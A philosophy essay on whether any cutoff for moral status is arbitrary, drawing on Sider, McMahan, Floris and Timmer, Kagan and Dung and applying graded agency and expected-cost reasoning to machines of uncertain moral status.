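Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, presses premise 3, the point about size, against the large moral gap McMahan sees between persons and other beings. Ebert observes that we all once had mental lives no more complex than a grown dog's, and that the relevant capacities then developed gradually. McMahan's view implies that each of us crossed the line at some moment, which Ebert finds "too weird to believe". A cutoff for baldness may be just as arbitrary, but nothing important depends on whether it is set at 122 hairs or 123.

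McMahan has proposed an intermediate status, in which protection against being killed for the sake of others rises smoothly with psychological capacity from the level of animals to the level of persons, then stays flat. This removes the jump, but Ebert thinks the variations objection still applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four children score 98, 99, 101 and 102 for psychological capacity, and that protection rises with the score up to 100. Preventing a certain amount of harm to others could then justify killing the first child but not the second. But any amount that justified killing the third would also justify killing the fourth, even though their scores also differ by one point.

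A natural break at 100 would help with that objection, because the theorist could say what begins there. It might not help with Ebert's main complaint, since a natural break can be tiny. A real break separates the clockwork mouse that never adapts to the cheese from the one that adapts on one trial in a billion.

Theodore Sider's *Hell and Vagueness* (2002) applies the same idea of proportion to the afterlife. Sider considers the doctrine that God sends everyone to either heaven or hell, that some people go to each, and that hell is much worse. He argues that this would be unjust, because justice forbids treating people very differently when they are very similar in the relevant respects. For example, it would be unfair to pay Sally far more than Jimmy if her work is only very slightly better. *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice* (2008) states the principle as "Similar cases deserve similar treatment."

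Sider first imagines that God judges people by how many obscenities they have uttered. If we line people up by their totals, with no numbers missing, there must be a pair who differ by a single obscenity, one in heaven and the other in hell. The same happens with kind acts or charitable donations. Even faith, which may seem all or nothing, has borderline cases, such as the drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday.

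Some philosophers, known as *epistemicists*, think that every vague word has an exact boundary, even if we can't find it. Sider replies that such a boundary would have no special moral significance. If he lost a hair in the shower one morning and learned that this had made him bald, he would have no more reason to lament that hair than the one he had lost the day before. So a boundary can be sharp and independent of anyone's decision without carrying moral weight.

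He also considers whether God might ensure that nobody falls near the line. He objects that everything morally relevant we encounter is a "smear" without such gaps, and he is inclined to think that God shouldn't use a standard that would be unjust in other possible cases. The gap between living apes and humans is easier to believe in than a gap between the faithful and the faithless, but his second objection would still apply to a threshold placed there, since it would seem fair only because the beings in between died out.

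Nobody hands out moral status the way God hands out places in heaven, so a machine that falls just short of it has no one to accuse of unfairness. But we do decide how to treat that machine and one that narrowly qualifies. If we may scrap the first for parts but must make sacrifices for the second, something about the machines ought to explain why.

Sider's principle doesn't rule out every sharp threshold, however. If $d(x,y)$ is how much two beings differ in the respects that matter morally, the principle says roughly that

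$$|M(x)-M(y)|\le k\,d(x,y)$$

for some constant *k*. Suppose that ten thousand upgrades take a thermostat from a status of 0 to a status of 1, that the whole series covers a distance of 1, and that *k* is 2. If the upgrades are all equally important, none can raise the device's status by more than 0.0002. One upgrade could raise it from 0 to 1 only if that upgrade covered at least half of the whole distance by itself. So a natural break could justify a momentous change in status if it made a momentous difference. Sider's argument leaves room for this, since he says only that he can't think of a plausible criterion that is precise, doesn't come in degrees and doesn't depend on arbitrary choices.

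It is hard to say what determines these distances, for the same reason that it was hard to say whether two steps on a scale of agency are equal. Sider and Ebert rely on our judgment that certain differences are tiny. That judgment is safe when the difference is a single electron in someone's brain, as in one of Sider's examples, but much less safe when the difference is the first plan a machine ever makes.

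Premise 3 is easiest to accept when the change in status is modest. A being that starts to make choices might acquire a new claim to have those choices respected. If its choices are few and trivial, that claim will rarely require anything of us. So a new claim can begin at a definite point without greatly changing how much the being matters overall. McMahan's chasm between persons and everyone else would need a much larger break.

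### Does consciousness escape the problem?

Ebert concludes that people can keep their full and equal moral status only if it rests on a yes-or-no property that isn't a threshold on something graded. He tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the creature. In a passage that Zuolo quotes, Ebert says this would separate "somebodies" from "somethings". He grants there that consciousness could be seen as a matter of degree, but thinks the yes-or-no view is at least as plausible to begin with.

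Zuolo objects that consciousness is just another range property, and he makes the same objection to Alasdair Cochrane, who bases equal moral worth on having interests. Having interests depends on things like memory, the ability to feel pain and the kind of nervous system an animal has. These all come in degrees, so some particular combination of levels has to be enough. But this shows only that consciousness depends on graded properties. Freezing also depends on a graded property, temperature, and still has a sharp threshold. Zuolo himself says he hasn't ruled out that some natural property is all or nothing.

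So it matters whether there can be borderline cases of consciousness, in which a creature is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. The main reason to doubt that there can be is that we can't seem to imagine one. Even the dimmest glow or the faintest ache is still an experience. Elsewhere in his dissertation, Ebert imagines Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who ages backwards into infancy, continuing to regress until he experiences only darkness, and then not even that. The contents of his mind become simpler gradually, but it is tempting to think that there must be a last moment at which he experiences anything.

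Imagination may be poor evidence about whether consciousness has borderline cases. Imagining a state from the inside means imagining experiencing it, so we couldn't imagine a borderline case even if many existed. Brains seem to change gradually as a foetus develops, as someone falls asleep and as one species evolves into another. If consciousness depends entirely on the brain, a perfectly sharp boundary implies that some tiny physical change switches it on. Godfrey-Smith therefore infers that experience arose gradually. One could answer that consciousness appears abruptly, as ice does when water freezes, but nobody has established a law that would explain where the change occurs.

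Consciousness is therefore a slightly better candidate for a natural threshold than autonomy. We can easily describe a half-autonomous person, such as a ten-year-old, but it is hard to make sense of a half-experience. Still, using consciousness to escape the arbitrariness objection depends on the unsettled claim that it doesn't come in degrees.

Even if consciousness is all or nothing, premise 3 remains. Kirby asks the philosopher George Sher, who bases equality on having a subjective point of view, why more consciousness shouldn't be more important. If more consciousness isn't more important, then a creature whose whole mental life is one dim flicker of blue is the moral equal of an adult human. Ebert accepts much of this, arguing that the reason it is normally wrong to kill an adult human applies equally to infants and a wide range of animals. Many people will find his conclusion harder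 to believe than an arbitrary threshold.

This escape isn't available in any case to someone who thinks that agency can confer moral status without consciousness. Mogensen notes that on some plausible views autonomy entails consciousness, and says that philosophers have neglected questions about what autonomy is. If those views are right and consciousness begins sharply, nothing below that point could be autonomous. But a mouse may well be conscious without being autonomous, so autonomy would begin somewhere higher, and that starting point would still need its own explanation.

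## If there is no natural break, is every cutoff arbitrary?

If no theory explains where autonomy begins, anyone who wants a threshold there has to choose one. Several philosophers deny that this is a serious problem. They think the threshold for moral status is merely vague, like the boundary between day and night, and that people manage well with vague boundaries.

### Arbitrary, vague or unknown

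A boundary can be arbitrary without being vague. The voting age is precise, but nobody has a good reason for setting it at 18 rather than at 18 and a month. The boundary of "tall" is vague. You could measure a man of 180 cm to the nearest atom and still not know whether he is tall, because there is nothing more to find out. A boundary can also be unknown without being vague or arbitrary. The strength of a submarine's hull determines how deep it can safely go, even if the crew don't know that depth.

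Floris and Timmer call a threshold vague if it is indeterminate whether some degrees of the status-conferring property are enough to meet it, even to someone who knows everything about the beings in question. A threshold can be both vague and arbitrary. For example, "roughly 5" is vague, and it is also arbitrary if there is no reason to prefer it to "roughly 8".

### "It's only vague"

Allen Buchanan bases moral status on the capacity to hold others to account, and be held to account, by giving and responding to reasons. He concedes that the lower boundary of this capacity may be fuzzy, but says we can still identify beings that clearly have it. Carter thinks any threshold of such importance is bound to be vague. Christiano accepts that the threshold may be so vague that we don't know exactly when we have crossed it, which sounds more like an unknown boundary than a vague one.

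Floris and Timmer develop this reply before rejecting it. Almost everyone agrees that a minimum voting age of 3 is too low and one of 30 is too high, and further thought might narrow the range to between 16 and 21. We might narrow the range for moral status in the same way. The location of that range would not be arbitrary. We would still have to make some arbitrary decisions about how to treat borderline beings within it, but we could err on the side of caution.

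One objection to a grey area is that it has sharp edges of its own. Suppose a degree of autonomy below 4 is definitely too little for moral status, 6 or more is definitely enough, and anything in between is borderline. A being at 3.9 then definitely lacks moral status, while a nearly identical being at 4 is a borderline case. There are now two sharp lines to justify, at 4 and at 6, instead of one.

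Their other objection is that too much depends on moral status to leave its cutoff imprecise, since it determines whether others can owe a being anything. An imprecise rule like "You can play outside until it gets dark" works because it hardly matters if a child comes in ten minutes late.

### Does the grey area have edges?

Defenders of vagueness can deny that the grey area has sharp edges. Twilight is borderline between day and night, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on vagueness points out, we are just as unsure when twilight begins. "Borderline case" would then have borderline cases too, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. Twilight has no first second, yet noon isn't twilight, so a grey area without cutoffs need not spread over the whole scale, as Floris and Timmer say it would.

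Higher-order vagueness is controversial. Some philosophers cite as evidence against it the fact that nobody talks about "borderline borderline cases". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the result is confusing, not because it is meaningless. Bobzien (2013) argues in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* that recent critics who call the idea incoherent or paradoxical have confused it with a different kind of borderline borderline case.

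The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* uses a distribution of possible cutoffs for "tall", centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, instead of a single cutoff. A man of 170 cm is above about 2% of these cutoffs, one of 175 cm is above 16%, and one of 190 cm is above 98%. The percentage never quite reaches 0 or 100, so the grey area doesn't suddenly start at any height.

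This seems a good answer to the objection about edges, but it doesn't answer the original charge, because someone still has to choose the 180 and the 5. For "tall", those numbers can come from how people use the word, but how people talk is a poor guide to who matters morally, since whole societies have talked as if slaves didn't matter. Arneson (1999) makes a similar complaint in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* He allows that the line between persons and non-persons might be thick, with beings of indeterminate status inside it, but he thinks its exact location still seems arbitrary.

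Epistemicists answer the objection about edges more simply. They hold that the boundary is exact and that the grey area is only our ignorance of where it lies. If they are right, there is also an exact degree of agency at which the words "has moral status" start to apply to a being. But if people had used those words slightly differently, the boundary would presumably have been somewhere else. It is hard to see how a boundary that depends on word use could justify sacrificing one being and protecting another with almost the same degree of agency. Sider's example of the lost hair was meant to show this.

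In *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, Collins rejects epistemicism and suggests that the solution may lie in fuzzy logic, where statements can be true to a degree. It might then be 0.16 true that a certain device has moral status, and moral theorists would have to explain what we owe such a device. The natural answer is that we owe it a little, but then our obligations would increase gradually instead of starting at a threshold.

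### Heaps and upgrades

The arbitrariness objection looks like an old paradox. *Vagueness*, an article for the *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Language*, illustrates the paradox with a heap of rice. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet if you keep removing grains, you end up without a heap. Similarly, no single upgrade to the thermostat seems to give it moral status, yet the device at the end of the series may well have it. Nearly everyone thinks the reasoning about heaps contains a mistake, and perhaps the arbitrariness objection contains the same one.

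Floris and Timmer accept that some upgrade makes the difference, so that reply doesn't answer them, though it would be a good reply to someone who argued that no upgrade could. They ask what justifies treating the devices on either side of that upgrade differently. Nobody has to justify the point at which a heap of rice stops being a heap, because we have no obligations to heaps.

### Any amount at all

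Shelly Kagan avoids choosing a level by saying that any degree of autonomy gives a being some moral standing. Floris and Timmer describe three forms that such a view could take. Status might rise steadily with autonomy, it might rise and gradually flatten out, or it might be the same for every being with any autonomy at all. (All three still need an account of where autonomy begins.)

The version that flattens out looks like an attractive compromise, because it could make people nearly equal. Suppose that a being with an amount *a* of autonomy has a status of

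$$\frac{10a}{a+1}.$$

Two adults with 50 and 100 units of autonomy then have statuses of 9.8 and 9.9. But a dolphin with 9 units has a status of 9, and even a mouse with 1 unit has a status of 5. If we replace the 1 in the formula with 20, so that the curve flattens later, the dolphin falls to 3.1, but the adults spread out to 7.1 and 8.3. So a curve of this shape can bring people closer to equal status only by also bringing dolphins closer to people, and it never makes people with different autonomy exactly equal.

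The flat version makes people exactly equal, but it gives the same status to Arneson's creature that sets itself three simple goals in its life. Arneson uses the creature to show that we value the capacity to set sensible goals and choose between them at a reasonable pace, weighing complicated considerations, rather than the bare capacity to set goals. This fuller capacity comes in degrees.

Arneson has a similar example for reflection. He imagines deer that sometimes feel revulsion at their ordinary desire to graze and briefly want that desire to go away. This wish doesn't come from reasoning and has no further effect. These "Frankfurt deer" have a second-order volition, which their closest relatives lack, but it would be absurd to call them persons because of it. Arneson also imagines aliens who think hard about what is good and almost always act accordingly. Their desires fit their judgment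 so well that they never form desires about their desires. He is inclined to count these aliens as persons. If he is right, having some second-order volitions rather than none is a real difference in structure, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for personhood.

Kagan doesn't want to say that some ordinary people matter more than others. He argues that moral rules have to suit beings with our limited knowledge and motivation, who couldn't keep track of endless degrees of status. So he proposes a few levels, perhaps five or six, with all normal adults on the same one. Floris and Timmer point out that levels need thresholds, which brings back the arbitrariness objection. But Kagan at least gives a reason for having cutoffs that doesn't depend on finding a natural break.

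### A status in between

McMahan gives an intermediate status to beings when it would be arbitrary to say either that they have autonomy or that they lack it. According to Floris and Timmer, he thinks the status of these beings really is in between, and is not proposing to treat them as if they had full moral status in case they do.

Suppose that beings below the grey area have a status of 4 and beings above it have 10. A middle tier at 7 replaces one jump of 6 with two jumps of 3. A status that rises smoothly through the grey area has no jumps, but it still has to start rising somewhere and stop somewhere. If it rises from 4 to 10 between the fourth and sixth degrees of autonomy, each degree adds 3 points there and none higher up. A critic can ask what is special about those two degrees.

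Arneson is more worried about differences above the grey area. Suppose the grey area is wide enough that the difference between its two ends clearly matters morally. Someone might then claim that the wisest saints differ from the most unreflective villains by just as much, and that this difference matters too. Arneson asks what is wrong with this claim and doesn't find a satisfactory answer.

DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, take a gradualist approach to rights. They base moral status on sentience but full rights on narrative identity, an understanding of one's life as a sort of story. However, awareness of oneself over time comes in degrees. A two-year-old may try hard at toilet training so that his mother will be pleased when she gets home, and a dog may hide a bone because people have taken its bones away before. DeGrazia and Millum consider counting such beings as persons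 but reject the idea because it would only move the cutoff.

They propose weaker rights instead, which are easier to override when enough is at stake. On their view, elephants might have stronger rights than cats because they seem more aware of themselves over time. Beings without any "significant" awareness of this kind have no rights, although their interests still count. Deciding what counts as "significant" requires another cutoff, but a much less troubling one, because a being just above it would have only very weak rights.

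### Making the step smaller

Floris and Timmer's own proposal, the *moderate discontinuity view*, also makes less depend on the cutoff. They accept that any threshold for moral status is arbitrary and conclude that crossing it should make only a moderate difference. If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, that should be mainly because at least one of them is far from the threshold.

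In their example, a dolphin has the status-conferring property to degree 4, a three-year-old child to degree 6 and an adult to degree 10. The threshold is at degree 5, and a being's moral status determines how much its interests weigh. On the usual view, which they call the strong discontinuity view, the dolphin has a status of 4 and the child has a status of 10. The moderate view comes in three versions, and the table's figures for them are only illustrations.

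| Being | Degree | Strong view | Moderate, unequal above 5 | Moderate, equal above a small step | Moderate, equal with no step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Child | 6 | 10 | 6.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 7 | 5 |

If we can add up the interests of different beings, then on the strong view it takes three dolphins to outweigh one child facing the same harm (12 against 10). On the version with equality above a small step, it takes only two (8 against 7).

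The table also shows that the moderate view conflicts with what many people believe, which is both that all persons are equal and that persons matter far more than any other animal. On the moderate view, the child can't matter far more than the dolphin, because they are close together on opposite sides of an arbitrary line. If the adult is the child's equal, then neither can the adult. In the version with inequality above the threshold, the adult counts for over two and a half times as much as the dolphin, but also for more than the child.

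Floris and Timmer keep the view that persons are equals but give up the view that persons are greatly superior to other animals. They conclude that modest medical improvements or entertainment can't justify harming dolphins or apes, and that preserving these animals' habitats can sometimes outweigh important human interests, such as expanding commercial agriculture.

This conflict depends on where actual beings lie on the scale. If the highest animal were at 2 and the lowest person at 9, every person could have a status of 7 and no animal more than 2. Persons would then be equal and count for at least 3.5 times as much as any animal, without a large step at the threshold. But such a wide gap is hard to believe in given very young children, and the conflict would return if engineers built machines that filled it.

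One might also object that if there is no reason to put the threshold at 5 rather than 4, even a small step in status there is unjustified. The version without a step avoids this, but someone still has to choose where the rise in status stops. Floris and Timmer would presumably answer that every theory has to make some arbitrary choice, and that the choice is easier to accept when less depends on it. That seems right. They also apply this idea to the threshold between having no moral status and having some, so the first upgraded thermostat to qualify would matter only slightly more than the one before it.

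### Choosing a cutoff by its consequences

There can be good reasons for a cutoff even without a natural break. DeGrazia and Millum defend giving legal rights to all humans from birth, although newborn babies aren't persons in their sense. A law that tried to identify when each child becomes a person would be very hard to apply, whereas everyone can tell whether a baby has been born. They think the social benefits of including infants are great and the drawbacks small. They admit that this practical argument depends on a society's attitudes, and might fail in a society untroubled by experiments on unwanted infants.

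If a being may or may not have moral status, we can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *H* be the cost of wrongly excluding a being, *C* the cost of wrongly including one, and *p* the probability that this being has moral status. Leaving it unprotected has an expected cost of *pH*, and protecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Protecting it is therefore better when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

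If the two mistakes are equally bad, we should protect the being when *p* is above 0.5. If wrongly excluding it is nine times as bad, we should protect it when *p* is above 0.1.

Suppose the probability that a thermostat has moral status rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the ten thousand upgrades. If *H* is nine times *C*, the cutoff comes after upgrade 1,000. This cutoff isn't arbitrary in the way a randomly chosen number would be, because moving it to upgrade 2,000 would leave some devices unprotected even though the expected loss from excluding them was more than twice the expected loss from including them.

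The next device, after upgrade 1,001, is treated differently from the one before it even though the two barely differ, which is the basis of the arbitrariness objection. But protecting it is better than not protecting it by only about 0.001*C*. If we put the cutoff one upgrade too late, we lose almost nothing in expectation, so we hardly need a reason for choosing that exact upgrade.

The rule can also give different cutoffs for different protections. Backing up a device before wiping it might take very little effort. If *H* is 99 times *C*, a 1% chance of moral status is enough to require a backup. Giving the device a vote could do a lot of damage if it is a mere tool. If *C* is four times *H*, we should require a probability above 80% before giving it one. The estimates of *H* and *C* rest on moral judgments, but people can give reasons for those judgments and argue about them.

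### Uncertain about what?

A critic can object that this calculation treats arbitrariness as if it were uncertainty about a fact. Suppose we know everything about how a device works, and its agency scores 4.5 on an agreed scale. One theorist puts the threshold at 4 and another at 5, and neither has a reason to prefer their number to the other's. If there is no fact about who is right, it makes no sense to say that the device has a 50% chance of having moral status, because no discovery could show whether it does.

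Floris and Timmer think that precaution and expected value can help us deal with a vague threshold, but that an arbitrary one requires us to change the theory of moral status itself. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, because on their definition there is also no hidden fact about whether a borderline case meets a vague threshold. If probabilities require such a fact, they don't apply to borderline cases of either kind of threshold.

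Still, much of our uncertainty about moral status concerns facts. We may not know whether a machine forms plans, or whether its plans affect what it does. We may also be unsure whether moral status depends on agency or sentience, a question many philosophers think has a right answer. The calculation makes sense for both kinds of uncertainty. It is doubtful only where the choice would still be arbitrary after we had settled everything else.

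We could apply the same formula to that remainder by letting *p* stand for the share of reasonable cutoffs that a device exceeds. If every cutoff between 4 and 6 is equally reasonable, a device at 4.5 exceeds a quarter of them, so *p* is 0.25 and we would protect the device if *H* is more than three times *C*. This would be a compromise between reasonable standards, not a bet on which one is true. It may be a sensible way to decide, but someone still has to defend the range from 4 to 6 and explain why a compromise should follow this formula and not another.

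### When agency has several dimensions

All these proposals assume that we can put beings in order on a single scale. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that agency has five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: how far the system aims at certain states in many situations and keeps to them when disturbed.
- *Autonomy*: how far it acts without someone else setting it going, and relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designers built in. (This is a thinner notion than the autonomy that Kagan and McMahan have in mind.)
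- *Efficacy*: how far it can change the world without help.
- *Planning*: how far ahead it can plan.
- *Intentionality*: how far it acts for reasons, which involves having beliefs and may require reflecting on its reasons.

A system's scores on the five dimensions make up its agency profile. According to Dung, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Most pairs may not meet this condition. If scores on the five dimensions were unrelated, the chance of one system in a pair scoring higher than the other on all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The scores are probably related, which would make more pairs comparable, but a machine that plans well and can't act without help will often have neither more nor less agency overall than an animal.

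Dung asks which dimensions of agency would matter if agency gave a being moral status, though he doesn't claim that it does. He thinks a being needs some goal-directedness to have interests based on agency, but that goal-directedness doesn't make those interests matter to the being. Planning gives a being long-term goals, which may make killing it worse. Reflecting on its interests and endorsing them might be what makes them matter. So even a theorist who bases moral status entirely on agency might need one cutoff for a right not to be killed and another for having moral status at all.

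A cutoff is a point on one scale, a line in two dimensions, and in five a surface that separates the profiles that qualify from those that don't. The shape of that surface depends on how much each dimension counts. Suppose machine A scores 8 for planning and 2 for intentionality, machine B scores 3 and 6, and a machine needs an average of 5 to qualify. If both dimensions count equally, A averages 5 and qualifies, but B averages 4.5 and doesn't. If intentionality counts twice as much as planning, A averages 4 and B averages 5, so only B qualifies.

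The weights therefore need justification as much as the number 5 does. They also depend on the units. Someone who measured planning by the logarithm of the number of steps, instead of the number itself, would need different weights to get the same results. A theorist could avoid weights by requiring a minimum score on every dimension, but would then have to defend five minimums.

We can sometimes do without weights. If we are sure that one being qualifies, then any being that scores at least as high on every dimension should qualify too. But that doesn't help with beings that score high on some dimensions and low on others. People with locked-in syndrome can move only their eyes, so Dung concludes that they lack efficacy, though they score highly on everything else. A minimum for efficacy would deny them moral status, and any weight on efficacy would lower their score. Almost everyone would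 respond by leaving efficacy out. That is surely right, but we are confident about it because we already know that these people matter, which we don't know about a machine with the same profile.
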